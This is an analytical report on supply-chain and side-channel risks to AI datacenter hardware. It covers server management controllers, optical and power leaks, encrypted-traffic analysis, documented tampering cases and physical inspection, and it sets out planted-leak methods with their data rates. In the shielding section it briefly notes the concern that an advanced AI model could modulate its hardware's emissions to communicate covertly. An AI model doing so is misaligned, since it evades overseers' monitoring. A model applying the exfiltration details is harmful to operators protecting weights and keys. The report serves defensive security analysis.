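As many as 75,000 of the controllers reachable from the internet still had a weakness made public in 2013. These controllers are in business servers of all kinds, and a company that builds AI clusters probably wouldn't expose its own to the internet. The figure for internal networks is more relevant, because an attacker who has broken into an ordinary office computer may be able to reach the controllers there.

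runZero lists affected products from the American companies Dell, HPE, Supermicro and AMI, the Chinese company H3C and the Japanese company Fujitsu. It advises operators to install fixes promptly, put controllers on a dedicated management network and watch that network closely. Moore goes further and recommends isolating each controller from the others, which would also limit the mass restarts that Eclypsium described. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* notes that many of the flaws require the attacker to log in first, although others might remove that obstacle. In September, runZero's todb (2026), in *Lights Out*, disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, whose source code anyone can read. Open code lets outsiders look for flaws, but somebody still has to find them.

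Server boards have other weak points besides the controller. In October, Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026) relayed a report of a flaw, rated 9.5 out of 10 for severity, in start-up firmware that most server vendors use. An exploit was already circulating, according to Harper's *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* (2026). In September, NVIDIA fixed 14 flaws in its Infrastructure Controller, software that automates server setup and upkeep. One was rated 9.8, according to the Japanese news site Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026).

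Most of this equipment came from American and Taiwanese brands. SecurityWeek names the makers with servers confirmed to have the AMI flaw as HPE, which is American, Asus and ASRock, which are Taiwanese, and Lenovo, which is Chinese. The same article lists Dell, NVIDIA, Huawei and Inspur among the companies whose devices use AMI's controller technology, so an American server and a Chinese one may run firmware written by the same company. Lists of known flaws partly reflect where researchers look, so they don't show that Western firmware is worse than Chinese firmware, but they do show that equipment bought from a friendly country can still have many flaws for attackers to exploit.

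### A hostile maker need not wait for a mistake

A part's origin still matters. In each of these cases, an outsider found a mistake that the maker had good reason to fix. A hostile maker could put a weakness exactly where it wanted one and would have no reason to remove it.

In its July order on component parts, the FCC writes that a maker could add malicious logic, firmware or hidden functions to a chip. It agrees with Chris McGuire that one actor anywhere in the design or manufacturing chain could do so. The order describes management controllers as parts that "govern other controllers". The FCC also says that antivirus software and firewalls generally can't detect malicious circuitry.

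Firmware is easier to replace than circuitry, but the maker normally signs its own updates, so malicious firmware from a hostile maker would pass the kind of check that Binarly had to get around. Attestation, in which a device reports the firmware it has loaded, wouldn't show that the firmware is malicious unless somebody independent had examined it. Installing every update quickly is the right response to accidental flaws, but it also gives a hostile supplier a way to deliver new code to every machine.

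How much danger a planted flaw adds depends on how well the operator deals with ordinary ones. Where nearly 29% of controllers have a critical flaw, a state has little need to plant another. An accidental flaw costs less, works on several brands and doesn't reveal who used it, while a deliberate one could ruin the manufacturer's foreign sales if anyone found it. But a site that aims for RAND's top security levels will have patched the known flaws and isolated its controllers, and a planted flaw is one of the few that would remain.

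Chinese companies are strongest in transceivers, which have the fewest privileges, and much weaker in switches, which have many more. Server boards carry the most powerful controller, and their makers are the hardest to identify. If an operator can investigate only some suppliers, the boards look like a better place to start than the transceivers.

The comparison below assumes standard parts that an attacker has taken over.

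| Part | What it can see | What it can alter | Path out | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transceiver | The signal on one link, which a standard module can't interpret | The quality of its own link, or whether it works at all | None of its own | The host can load new firmware, and staff can swap a module in about two minutes |
| Switch | All traffic through it, or only addresses, sizes and timing if the servers encrypt | Routes and delays for every attached server, and the data itself if unencrypted | Its management connection, and for front-end switches the normal route outside | Staff can update the software, but usually have to interrupt many links |
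| Network card | Everything its server sends and receives, unless the server encrypts it first; more if the IOMMU is weak | Its server's traffic, and any memory it has permission to write | Its own packets, on whatever network it connects to | New firmware usually means restarting the card or server |
| Management controller | Sensors, logs and the console, and potentially everything once it takes over the server | Power, start-up firmware and the operating system | Its own network connection, even with the server off | Fixes may have to pass from the firmware's author through the server maker, and replacing the chip usually means replacing the board |

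## What can network hardware leak through side channels?

A compromised switch or controller sends data over a connection that somebody could monitor, but information can also leak through side channels that ordinary network monitoring won't catch. Several of the best-known side-channel leaks come from American equipment that wasn't designed to leak.

### Leaks in ordinary equipment

The indicator lights on modems and routers are fast enough to flash once for every bit that passes. In *Information Leakage from Optical Emanations* (2023, a reissue of their 2002 article), Loughry and Umphress tested 39 devices and found 14 (36%) whose lights reproduced the data, which they could read from at least 20 metres away. Both routers they tested leaked data through the lights for their links to other sites. The manual for one encryption device used by banks showed its lights wired to the unencrypted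 side, so they would have displayed the data the device was supposed to hide.

None of the Ethernet cards leaked data through their lights. *Optical TEMPEST* (Loughry, 2018) gives the likely reason. A few companies make the chips that drive Ethernet cables, and these chips make each flash long enough for a person to see, which blurs the individual bits together. Loughry and Umphress also put the practical limit of an ordinary light at about 10 megabits a second, and an 800-gigabit link is 80,000 times faster. A normal light in an AI datacenter can therefore show that a link is busy, but not what data it carries.

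Electronic equipment also gives off faint radio signals that vary with the data inside, a problem the NSA code-named TEMPEST. Wim van Eck reconstructed the images on computer screens from such signals in 1985, and *Reflecthernet* cites later work that recovered data from 10-megabit Ethernet. But the paper describes passive eavesdropping as inherently limited, because the signals are weak and noisy and depend on the target's shielding. Its researchers had to add a part to the cable to read 100-megabit traffic. The electronics at each end of an optical link also emit radio signals, but picking out one would presumably be much harder with eight fast lanes side by side in a hall full of identical machines.

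A computer's power use reveals what kind of work it is doing more readily than it reveals the data it holds. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) analyzes 930 five-second recordings of power use from one NVIDIA H200, an AI processor, as it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. The researchers' classifier distinguished training, answering requests and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't encountered before. They also tried four ways of disguising training as ordinary use, and an improved detector caught at least 99% of the training for three of them. They propose the method for outside inspectors checking compliance with AI agreements, but a spy could use it too.

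*Energon* (2025) found that power traces also vary with a model's number of layers and attention heads (the parallel units within a layer), architectural details that a developer may want to keep secret. However, both experiments measured processors. A transceiver uses far less power and would probably reveal much less.

Timing leaks have turned up in network cards themselves. A card that uses RDMA keeps records it needs in a small memory of its own, and it takes longer when it has to fetch a missing record from the server. *A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) measured a clear difference over a thousand trials of each case on the ConnectX-5, a card from Mellanox, the Israeli company that NVIDIA later bought. Because programs share the card's memory, one user can learn from the delays what another has been doing.

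*Pythia*, also from 2019, used the effect in a working attack that let one machine learn how others were using data on a shared server. *NVBleed* (2025) found timing leaks on the direct links between NVIDIA's AI processors too, even between separate virtual machines on Google Cloud. In all these cases the eavesdropper needs to run programs on the same equipment as the victim, so the leaks are a much greater concern for a developer that rents capacity alongside strangers than for one with its own building.

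### Reading the pattern of encrypted traffic

Chatbots usually send an answer a few words at a time, so the sizes and timing of the packets can reveal something about the conversation even when it is encrypted. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or asked each of 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each version 100 times. They added 11,716 unrelated questions and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing alone.

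For 17 of the 28 models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that reaches 100% only if they find every target conversation without a false alarm. Google's Gemini models (82 to 84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71 to 78%) leaked less, perhaps because they send more words in each packet. McDonald and Bar Or tried random padding, sending words in batches and adding extra packets, all of which reduced the leak but didn't eliminate it.

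They also projected that, if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target topic, they could catch 5 to 20% of the target conversations for 17 models with no false alarms. That looks optimistic. For even half of its flags to be correct at those odds, a classifier could wrongly flag no more than one unrelated conversation in 50,000 to 200,000. They had fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions per model, too few to measure a rate that low. Their evidence that topics leak is strong, but it doesn't yet show that near-perfect surveillance of a whole population is possible.

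*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) extends this line of work to traffic between several cooperating AI agents, and cites earlier studies that identified which model was answering or reconstructed parts of its replies. The eavesdropper only needs to see the encrypted traffic, which an internet provider already can. A compromised switch in the datacenter would see the same traffic, but replacing it wouldn't stop anyone outside from seeing it.

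### Leaks a hostile maker could plant

Loughry separates accidental emissions from those an attacker causes by planting something in the equipment. An accidental leak reveals whatever the equipment happens to give off, but an attacker can use a planted one to send out data of their choice without going through the network.

*Reflecthernet*'s cable implant leaks data by changing how the cable reflects a radio beam from nearby. It transmits nothing itself and needs no power supply. The idea goes back to the Great Seal bug, a listening device hidden in a carving that the Soviet Union gave to the American ambassador in 1945. *xLED* (2017) showed that a switch or router under an attacker's control could send over 1,000 bits a second through a single indicator light. *NICraft* (2025) describes malicious network card firmware that uses timing to infer how programs on the server use memory, and can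 exchange hidden messages with one of them. The firmware also detected when 20 users were typing, with a precision of over 96%.

How long each method would take depends heavily on what the attacker wants. An encryption key can be as short as 256 bits, while a large model's weights could plausibly take up a terabyte.

| Planted leak | Speed | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for a terabyte | What else the attacker needs |
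|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator light (*xLED*) | About 1,000 bits a second per light | A quarter of a second | About 250 years with one light | A camera or light sensor that can see it |
| Cable implant (*Reflecthernet*) | Up to 100 megabits a second | Microseconds | About 22 hours | Radio equipment nearby, and unencrypted traffic |
| Network card timing (*NICraft*) | 0.1 to 0.76 bits a second | 6 to 43 minutes | Over 300,000 years | A way to get the data from the card out of the building |

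Two of the three are useless for stealing weights, and the third works on a type of cable that is far slower than a cluster's main links. Keys are a more realistic target, though a stolen key is useful only to someone who can also obtain the data it protects.

A hostile manufacturer might only need to leave out a safeguard, which would look like careless engineering. Loughry notes that some Ethernet chips let a designer turn off the feature that blurs the lights. He speculates that high-frequency trading firms, which build their own network hardware to save microseconds, may have dropped it without realising why it was there. *A Double-Edged Sword* attributes the ConnectX-5 leak to vendors choosing speed and low cost over security. If a rival's card had the same leak, an investigator would have trouble proving it was deliberate.

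### How much the maker's nationality matters

For accidental leaks, the maker's nationality hardly matters. Cisco made the routers whose lights leaked information, and NVIDIA made the processor whose power use did. An operator who replaced every Chinese transceiver with an American one would still have all of these problems. The risk depends on who can get near the building, run programs in the cluster or monitor its outside lines.

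A manufacturer can plant a leak in every unit it ships, but most planted leaks still need a receiver. The receiver doesn't always have to get past the guards. Loughry cites a 2017 experiment in which a drone outside a building picked up signals from a computer's disk light, though this method needs a window. A state that can put radio equipment within a few metres of a server may well have an agent who could carry data out instead.

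Who made the hardware matters most at a site with an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks. A hostile component is already inside the site but can't send data out over the network, so its maker may find even a slow side-channel leak of a few keys worthwhile. The strictest draft security standard for AI datacenters assumes an air gap and also calls for heavy radio shielding.

### What 100 decibels means

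*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for radio shielding and power conditioning around the whole secure area. Inside it, every system that handles the protected models would also sit in a shielded rack enclosure that weakens signals by 100 decibels from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. These measures are meant to guard against spies and against the possibility that an advanced AI model could vary its hardware's emissions to communicate covertly.

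Decibels measure a ratio on a logarithmic scale:

attenuation in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(power before ÷ power after)

Every 10 decibels of shielding divides radio power by ten, so 100 decibels divides it by ten billion. In open air, radio power falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver one metre from the shielded rack would get roughly as weak a signal as one 100 kilometres from an unshielded rack. *Reflecthernet*'s method would work far less well, because its radio beam has to cross the shielding on the way in and again on the way out, losing 200 decibels in total, a factor of 10²⁰.

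Real enclosures shield some parts of that range better than others. ETS-Lindgren's *Series 81 Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosure* (2026), sold for use with the NSA specification that the draft cites, weakens radio waves up to 40 gigahertz by at least 100 decibels. It weakens magnetic fields by 100 decibels at 100 kilohertz, but by only 56 at 14 kilohertz (a factor of about 400,000) and 20 at 1 kilohertz (a factor of 100).

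The draft's figure for rack shielding may rest on a misreading of the NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994). The specification's requirement of 100 decibels from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz applies to the filters on power lines, and a separate chart gives the requirement for the walls. Thiergart and colleagues list the level of rack shielding as an open question, so a later version may change the figure.

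The weakness at low frequencies matters because *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* found that the power signature of AI work lies mostly below 20 kilohertz. But the measurements came from a current probe on a single processor, and low-frequency magnetic fields fade quickly with distance, so someone at the perimeter fence would probably pick up nothing useful.

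A shield can also leak through its openings. According to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, a room built to the US intelligence community's standard for secure rooms still needs shielding on all six sides, with special doors and filters, to be radio-secure. The NSA requires tests around every door frame, air duct and filter, and AI racks need a lot of power and cooling, which have to pass through the shield. Staff will also open the racks often, if only to replace failed transceivers, although the building's own shielding would still be in place.

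### What gets past the shield

Metal walls block light as well as radio, and the draft almost entirely bans windows. The walls don't stop timing leaks between programs in the same cluster, because the eavesdropper and the victim are both inside. They also don't hide the size and timing of packets on a fibre that leaves the building. The draft permits encrypted links between secure sites, and anyone who taps one could still see when the sites were busy and roughly how much they were sending.

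Power use is the hardest signal to hide, because the site has to get its electricity from somewhere. The NSA's filters work from 1 kilohertz upwards, so they don't remove slower changes. Training tends to produce slow changes because thousands of processors work and pause together at each step, and a step usually takes a large fraction of a second or longer. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes looking for that rhythm with a meter outside the chips, even if the operator tries to hide it. Its power traces come from a mathematical model, not a real site. Dedicated power conditioning of the kind the draft requires could smooth out some of the rhythm, but the electricity company would still know roughly how much power the site was using.

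## What do past supply-chain compromises show?

Laboratory experiments show what an attacker could do to network hardware, but the best evidence of what states have done is a small group of cases that governments, manufacturers or leaked documents have confirmed. The earliest began at a Swiss cipher company in the 1960s, and the latest ended with pagers exploding in Lebanon in 2024. Some of the most cited stories, such as the one about spy chips on Supermicro's server boards, have no such confirmation.

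### When the supplier works for a spy agency

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. In February 2020, the Washington Post and two European broadcasters revealed that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million. Their investigation, reprinted in the Daily Herald as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, drew on a 96-page internal CIA history and a parallel German account.

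The Americans had altered the machines' design even before the purchase. In 1967 Crypto released an electronic model whose inner workings the NSA had designed. Its output looked random but repeated itself often enough for American codebreakers to find the pattern. The machines had no crude back door and did not leak their keys. The NSA still had to intercept each message, but the weakness could cut months of codebreaking to seconds. Crypto sold a secure version of each product to friendly governments and a weak one to the rest of the world. At times in the 1980s, Crypto's machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded.

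Customers had reasons to be suspicious long before 2020. Documents released in the 1970s showed an NSA pioneer corresponding with Crypto's founder, and in 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman who didn't know that he was selling rigged equipment. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, found that Swiss intelligence had known about the foreign owners and the weak machines since autumn 1993 and had kept this from successive defence ministers. Swiss federal police investigated in 1994 and 1995 but failed to establish who owned the company. The BND left in the early 1990s, but the CIA continued until 2018. The public got proof half a century after the purchase, from the agencies' own histories. GPDel had no doubt that the CIA history was authentic.

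The Swiss government was also a Crypto customer. GPDel believes the government never received a weak machine, because its officials could inspect the devices and even influence their design. In its view, they could do this only with a company that developed and built the devices in Switzerland. The committee concluded that the government shouldn't buy encryption from foreign suppliers. But *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates parts of the committee's work into English, adds that officials learned between 2002 and 2008 that another Swiss manufacturer had sold insecure equipment to the federal government and two large companies. The Swiss broadcaster SRF later identified the firm as Omnisec. Switzerland seems to have been protected more by its access to the design than by the seller's nationality.

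Israel went further than the CIA and invented a supplier. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded, and walkie-talkies followed a day later. The pagers alone killed about 30 people. According to two retired Israeli agents who spoke on American television, Hezbollah had bought the walkie-talkies about ten years earlier, unaware that Israel was the seller (Superville, 2024, *Former agents explain how Israel got its exploding pager plan to work*). For the pagers, Israel's intelligence agency Mossad used shell companies, including one in Hungary, to draw the Taiwanese firm Gold Apollo into a partnership. Neither Gold Apollo nor Hezbollah knew that Mossad was behind the deal. In November, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office confirmed that he had approved the attack (DW, 2024, *Israel's PM acknowledges approval of Hezbollah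 pager attack*).

Israeli officials said they believed Hezbollah had taken apart some of the sabotaged pagers and might have X-rayed them, according to a Washington Post account quoted in Bruce Schneier's *More Details on Israel Sabotaging Hezbollah Pagers and Walkie-Talkies*. They said the explosive was virtually undetectable even in a dismantled pager. Those officials had an interest in frightening their enemies, and a retired Israeli agent said openly that Israel wanted them to feel vulnerable. But a Lebanese source with first-hand knowledge of the pagers also told Reuters, in an investigation carried by The Japan Times (2024), that X-rays wouldn't show the trigger. Reuters found that Israeli agents had also set up false online shops and posts so that a buyer who looked up the unfamiliar model would find a plausible history.

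### Parcels opened in transit

An attacker who doesn't control the supplier can tamper with equipment during delivery. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article in an internal NSA newsletter, describes how the agency did this ("SIGINT" is signals intelligence). Its staff intercepted servers, routers and other network devices on their way to targets around the world, took them to a secret location, installed "beacon implants", repackaged the devices and sent them on. In one case, an implant contacted the NSA's servers after several months, which let the agency survey the network and break in further.

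The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the newsletter in his 2014 book *No Place to Hide*, with a photograph of agents opening parcels. It is unusually good evidence because the NSA wrote it for its own staff, but it is biased. Its author managed part of the work and called such operations some of the most productive in the agency's hacking division. The newsletter doesn't specify whether the implants were chips, code or both. Other NSA papers suggest that such operations were routine. Maass's *Core Secrets* describes a programme of field teams whose tasks included "supply chain-enabling" and "hardware implant-enabling".

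*Cisco slams NSA for intercepting packages en route to customers* (The Desk, 2014) reports that Cisco, whose router appears in the photograph, was angry about the interceptions. The company had no part in the tampering. Even if Innolight or any other transceiver maker is honest, a state could likewise alter its products if it can get at the parcels. Altering whole consignments of cheap modules this way would be tedious, but altering a few switches or servers for a known customer would be much easier.

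### Altered code in American equipment

The American company Juniper Networks announced in December 2015 that an internal code review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of security devices that encrypt traffic between sites. *Where Did I Leave My Keys* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs the attack from dozens of old firmware versions. Someone had got into Juniper's source code by the summer of 2012 and made a small change that would let the intruder decrypt customers' traffic. A second change, in place by April 2013, added a secret password that gave full control of a device. Juniper shipped both in its official releases, so customers who checked that their software really came from Juniper would have found nothing wrong. The first change went unnoticed for more than three years, in a product the US government used.

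Testing the devices couldn't have exposed the first change. The intruder had replaced a few fixed numbers in the software that generates random values for encryption keys, and the altered version's output looked as random as the original's. Only someone who read the code and knew which numbers belonged there could have spotted it.

The intruder also had help from an older weakness. In 2008 Juniper's engineers had adopted a random number generator designed by the NSA, and had made other changes that left it open to anyone holding a secret number that matched one built into the software. Nobody outside the company knows whether anyone held that secret at first. In 2013 press reports strongly implied that the NSA had built the generator to be breakable, and Juniper wrongly assured customers that its products used it safely. An accredited laboratory had certified the software without noticing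 the flaw. Whatever the NSA's part, somebody else was then able to replace the built-in number with one whose matching secret they held. Juniper has declined to explain how it chose the design or the original numbers. PCrisk's *New Investigations Shed Light on the Juniper Attacks* describes the intruders as still largely unknown.

A larger operation against SolarWinds, an American maker of network management software, began in 2019. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Sella Nevo says that a group believed to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the company's update system and used it to install back doors at 18,000 organisations. The group then broke into about 200 of them by hand, including Microsoft, Cisco and the Pentagon. The intruders had around 14 months of undetected access. Leaving the other back doors unused must have helped them stay hidden, because those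 organisations had nothing odd to notice.

Attackers can also change a device's code after it is installed. *People's Republic of China-Linked Cyber Actors Hide in Router Firmware* (2023), which CISA issued with other American and Japanese agencies, describes a hacking group called BlackTech. The group broke into overseas subsidiaries of American and Japanese companies, gained administrator access to their routers, and replaced the firmware on some Cisco models with a version that let the hackers return without leaving a record. They moved from small branch offices towards the companies' headquarters.

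The BlackTech case isn't strictly a supply-chain attack, since the routers were clean when they arrived. The agencies also didn't name the victims or explain how anyone discovered the altered firmware, so it's hard to judge how well the method worked. The case is still useful to buyers because Chinese-linked hackers got persistent control of American routers without needing a Chinese company to make them.

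### Stories without proof

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had put chips the size of a grain of rice on server boards made for Supermicro. According to the datacenter news site DCD, Bloomberg alleged that Amazon had found the chips while considering whether to buy Elemental Technologies and had told the FBI, and that Apple had found one too. If true, this would be the clearest known case of a rival state tampering with server hardware at the factory.

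Apple disputed Bloomberg's claims in a letter to Congress, Amazon disputed the account of Elemental, and Supermicro said that it had never sold servers with malicious chips and that no government agency had contacted it (Fortune, 2018). The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said that they had "no reason to doubt" the companies, which is weaker than saying that they had checked (CyberScoop, *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story*). Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, thought the attack plausible but the story false. He argued that if someone had put the chips on many boards, a photograph would have appeared by then, and that there are easier and less obvious ways to plant a back door.

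Bloomberg published a longer version of the story in February 2021. It cited 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials who said that Supermicro's products had been under federal scrutiny for years, and described an FBI counterintelligence inquiry that began around 2012 and monitored a small group of Supermicro workers. Schneier (2021), in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*, introduced the new report without repeating his earlier doubts. Fortune (2021) quotes the security researcher Matt Tait, who was unconvinced and complained of "third- and fourth-hand sourcing" for a story that so many organisations had flatly denied. Supermicro (2021) denied the story again and quoted the NSA as saying that it "cannot confirm" the incident.

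The sources offer much better evidence that the FBI investigated Supermicro than that anyone found implants in its hardware. The FBI plausibly worried about Supermicro's suppliers and watched some of its workers, and a secret inquiry would be consistent with Supermicro's statement that no agency had ever contacted it. But in the years after Bloomberg's first report, nobody produced a chip, a photograph or a laboratory report, so the claim that Amazon and Apple found implants is unproven. The 2026 American prosecution linked to Supermicro doesn't support Bloomberg's claim either, because it concerns alleged export smuggling, not altered boards.

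Policy writers still cite the allegation. *China's Weaponization of Global Cyber Supply Chains*, from the American think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes the denials but argues that American companies are vulnerable to tampering in Chinese factories even if the story is false. That is true, but it means the story adds nothing to the argument. The article also cites a 2019 audit by the company Finite State that found many weaknesses resembling back doors in Huawei's firmware and nothing similar in Western competitors' equipment. Such weaknesses may still be accidental, and Britain set up a centre to evaluate Huawei's code.

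Reports in 2025 described undocumented communication devices inside Chinese power inverters, which convert current from sources such as solar panels for use on the grid. This claim is more specific than most because investigators can examine and test a radio. But an undeclared radio might be there for remote maintenance, so finding one doesn't establish its purpose. Whatever the purpose, it would harm an operator who had planned for an isolated device, because it adds a connection the plan didn't account for.

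The Daily Beast's *Musk's AI Fortress Hides a Secret That Trump Will Hate* says that Anthropic, the American AI company, reported in July 2025 that Chinese products in the AI supply chain had "periodically" turned out to contain "backdoors". As reported, the claim doesn't identify the products or who found the backdoors, so outsiders can't check it. The article covers the purchase of 2,000 tons of Chinese power transformers by Elon Musk's company xAI for a datacenter in Memphis. It also cites a warning from the security firm Gladstone AI that such transformers "can be used as back-doors for sabotage operations", and a 2021 US intelligence assessment that China's lead in grid equipment creates a risk. Both are judgements about what could happen, and neither reports that anyone found a compromised transformer.

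### What the confirmed cases have in common

| Case | Who did it | Stage | What they altered | How it came to light | Time hidden | Best confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | CIA, NSA and BND | Design | Encryption method | Leaked agency histories | About 50 years | Swiss parliamentary committee |
| Intercepted parcels | NSA | Delivery | Routers and servers | Leaked documents | At least four years, near enough | The NSA's own newsletter |
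| Juniper | Unknown | Maker's source code | Operating system of security devices | Maker's code review | Over three years | Juniper |
| SolarWinds | Group linked to Russian intelligence | Maker's update system | Network management software | Investigation after break-ins | About 14 months | SolarWinds and its victims |
| BlackTech | Group linked to China | In use | Router firmware | Not published | Not published | American and Japanese agencies |
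| Pagers and walkie-talkies | Israel | Manufacture and sale | Explosives added | Israel set them off | Walkie-talkies about ten years, pagers about eight months | Netanyahu's office |

In half of these cases the attackers changed only code, and all of those products were American. Schneier's remark that there are easier ways in than adding a chip fits these cases well. Code is easy to copy onto thousands of devices, leaves the hardware looking normal, and can arrive through the maker's own signed updates. Physical additions appear in cases where the attacker had possession of the goods. Mossad made them, and the NSA probably did in at least some of its parcels.

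None of the six cases matches the situation that worries American officials most, in which a company in a rival state knowingly ships tampered goods under its own name to a customer who knows where they come from. Crypto AG comes closest, but its customers thought it was a neutral Swiss firm. GPDel noted that foreign intelligence services have an interest in operating behind Swiss companies for this reason. Hezbollah thought its supplier was Taiwanese, so a rule against buying from rivals wouldn't have protected it. Nor would the rule have protected the American companies reached by the SolarWinds and BlackTech hackers. It might have helped some of the NSA's targets, who bought American routers while the United States was spying on them.

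An opponent of Chinese modules might take little comfort from this record, because suspicious buyers rarely become victims. Crypto AG's history supports that argument. The Soviet Union and China rightly suspected the company's Western ties and never bought its machines, so the machines never exposed Soviet or Chinese traffic, although the CIA learned a good deal from other countries' messages to Moscow and Beijing. Distrusting a supplier's connections can therefore work, but it worked in this case because the two governments guessed the real connection, which the company's Swiss address didn't reveal.

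Every spying operation on the list also had a way to get the information back. Crypto's customers sent their messages by radio and cable, where the NSA could collect them. Juniper's devices encrypted traffic that crossed public networks, so an intruder could record it outside the building. The NSA's beacons and the SolarWinds back doors contacted their operators over the internet, and BlackTech used internet-facing branch routers. The pagers needed only an incoming signal, which they were built to receive. A transceiver inside an AI cluster normally has no such route to the outside, and in a well-run cluster the attacker can't intercept traffic on the line either.

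The altered devices encrypted messages, routed traffic, ran software or received radio signals, and each handled something the attacker could use directly. None was a transceiver, and switches and server boards resemble these devices much more closely than plug-in optical modules do.

### The implants nobody has found

A successful implant stays hidden, so the public record contains only the failures, the leaks and the operations whose owners chose to end them. The lack of a known tampered transceiver therefore doesn't show that transceivers are safe. Of the six confirmed cases, only SolarWinds is known to have been discovered by a customer, the security firm FireEye, which found the back door while investigating a break-in on its own network. Hezbollah had Israel's walkie-talkies for about ten years. The Swiss committee saw a 2007 fact sheet stating that many manufacturers had built weaknesses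 into encryption devices for some of their customers, with American and allied agencies behind the practice. The public knows the names of very few of those manufacturers.

How much the lack of a known case should reassure a buyer depends on the chance that tampering would have become public by now if it had happened. Call that chance *d*. If false alarms are rare enough to ignore, then

odds of tampering after hearing nothing = odds before × (1 − *d*)

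Suppose a buyer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a maker has tampered with its modules. If tampering would have become public 30% of the time, hearing nothing lowers that estimate to about 7%. If it would have become public 90% of the time, the estimate falls to about 1%. Hearing nothing can't raise the estimate, though people sometimes treat the absence of evidence as a sign that the attacker must be clever.

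The value of *d* varies greatly with the kind of attack. Makers ship tens of millions of modules a year. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that someone would open any given tampered module, recognise the change and report it publicly, the chance of exposure would be about 0.1% for 1,000 tampered modules and over 99% for five million. The one-in-a-million figure is only illustrative, but this is why the missing photograph that Schneier points to is good evidence against extra chips having been added to boards in large numbers, and weak evidence against a few altered units having been sent to a chosen customer. Large cloud companies order so many modules that a maker will often know which customer a batch is for.

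The calculation assumes that each examination has an independent chance of finding the problem, which was not true in several of the confirmed cases. Hezbollah probably took pagers apart and found nothing. Governments could have dismantled every Crypto machine they owned without seeing that the mathematics was weak, and no test of Juniper's output would have shown the altered numbers. If a kind of inspection cannot detect a method, repeating it adds no evidence. Malicious firmware that waits for a rare condition could escape repeated inspections in this way, so the many modules that repairers and rivals have opened provide much better evidence about added hardware than about firmware.

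An implant that steals data has to send it somewhere, and each transmission gives the victim a chance to notice, especially in a datacenter whose operator monitors all outgoing traffic. An implant built only for sabotage can stay inactive for years. The objection is therefore stronger for sabotage than for espionage, and a transceiver's abilities are also better suited to sabotage.

The objection isn't specific to Chinese parts. American switches and Taiwanese server boards might contain undiscovered implants too, and the documented tampering includes American agencies working on American equipment. A buyer needs some other reason to think one maker's products are more likely to be compromised. CSIS offers one in China's security laws, including the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which it reads as obliging companies to help state intelligence and as letting the state insert flaws in their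 products or preserve them. That's a fair reason for a higher initial estimate, though the laws don't show that the state has used this power, and the CIA compromised Crypto AG's products without such a law by buying the company.

An operator can raise *d*, the chance of catching a planted change, by opening modules, comparing them with one another and reading their firmware. A clean result is then some evidence against tampering, at least of the kinds the examination could detect.

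## Can physical inspection find a tampered part?

Physical inspection can find many kinds of hardware tampering if the inspector knows what an untampered part looks like and the parts inspected include a tampered one. The methods range from opening the casing to photographing individual circuits. More invasive methods take longer and usually destroy the part. Most inspection methods reveal little about firmware, which needs separate checks.

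### Opening the casing

An inspector can start by weighing and measuring a module, then compare its circuit board with a photograph or another unit. These checks are good for finding hardware implants because added components take up space. Measuring the Plumspace module that benjojo dismantled would have been enough to expose it. An extra chip on a server board, like the one Bloomberg alleged, would also be visible in a comparison with a clean board, though checking a crowded board takes patience.

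X-rays show what lies under covers and inside chip packages. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, the hardware engineer Andrew Huang (2023) explains that an ordinary X-ray image shows the size of a chip and the wires that connect it to its package. Silicon is nearly transparent to X-rays, so the circuitry hardly appears. An X-ray can therefore reveal an extra chip hidden in a package, but not a Trojan in a chip's own circuitry.

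Untampered parts also differ from one another. After a batch of products failed, Huang surveyed microSD memory cards that were all sold as the same 2-gigabyte Kingston product. He dissolved their packaging, found very different chips inside, and suspected that some came from unauthorised production runs. Transceivers would vary in a similar way if their maker changed suppliers, so a buyer who finds an unfamiliar component needs the maker's list of approved substitutes and has to trust that list.

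The draft SL5 standard calls for physical inspection and tamper detection, but most organisations do less. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) report in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* that buyers mostly check whether a part works. These tests are fast but offer almost no protection against a change that doesn't affect normal behaviour.

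### Electrical fingerprints

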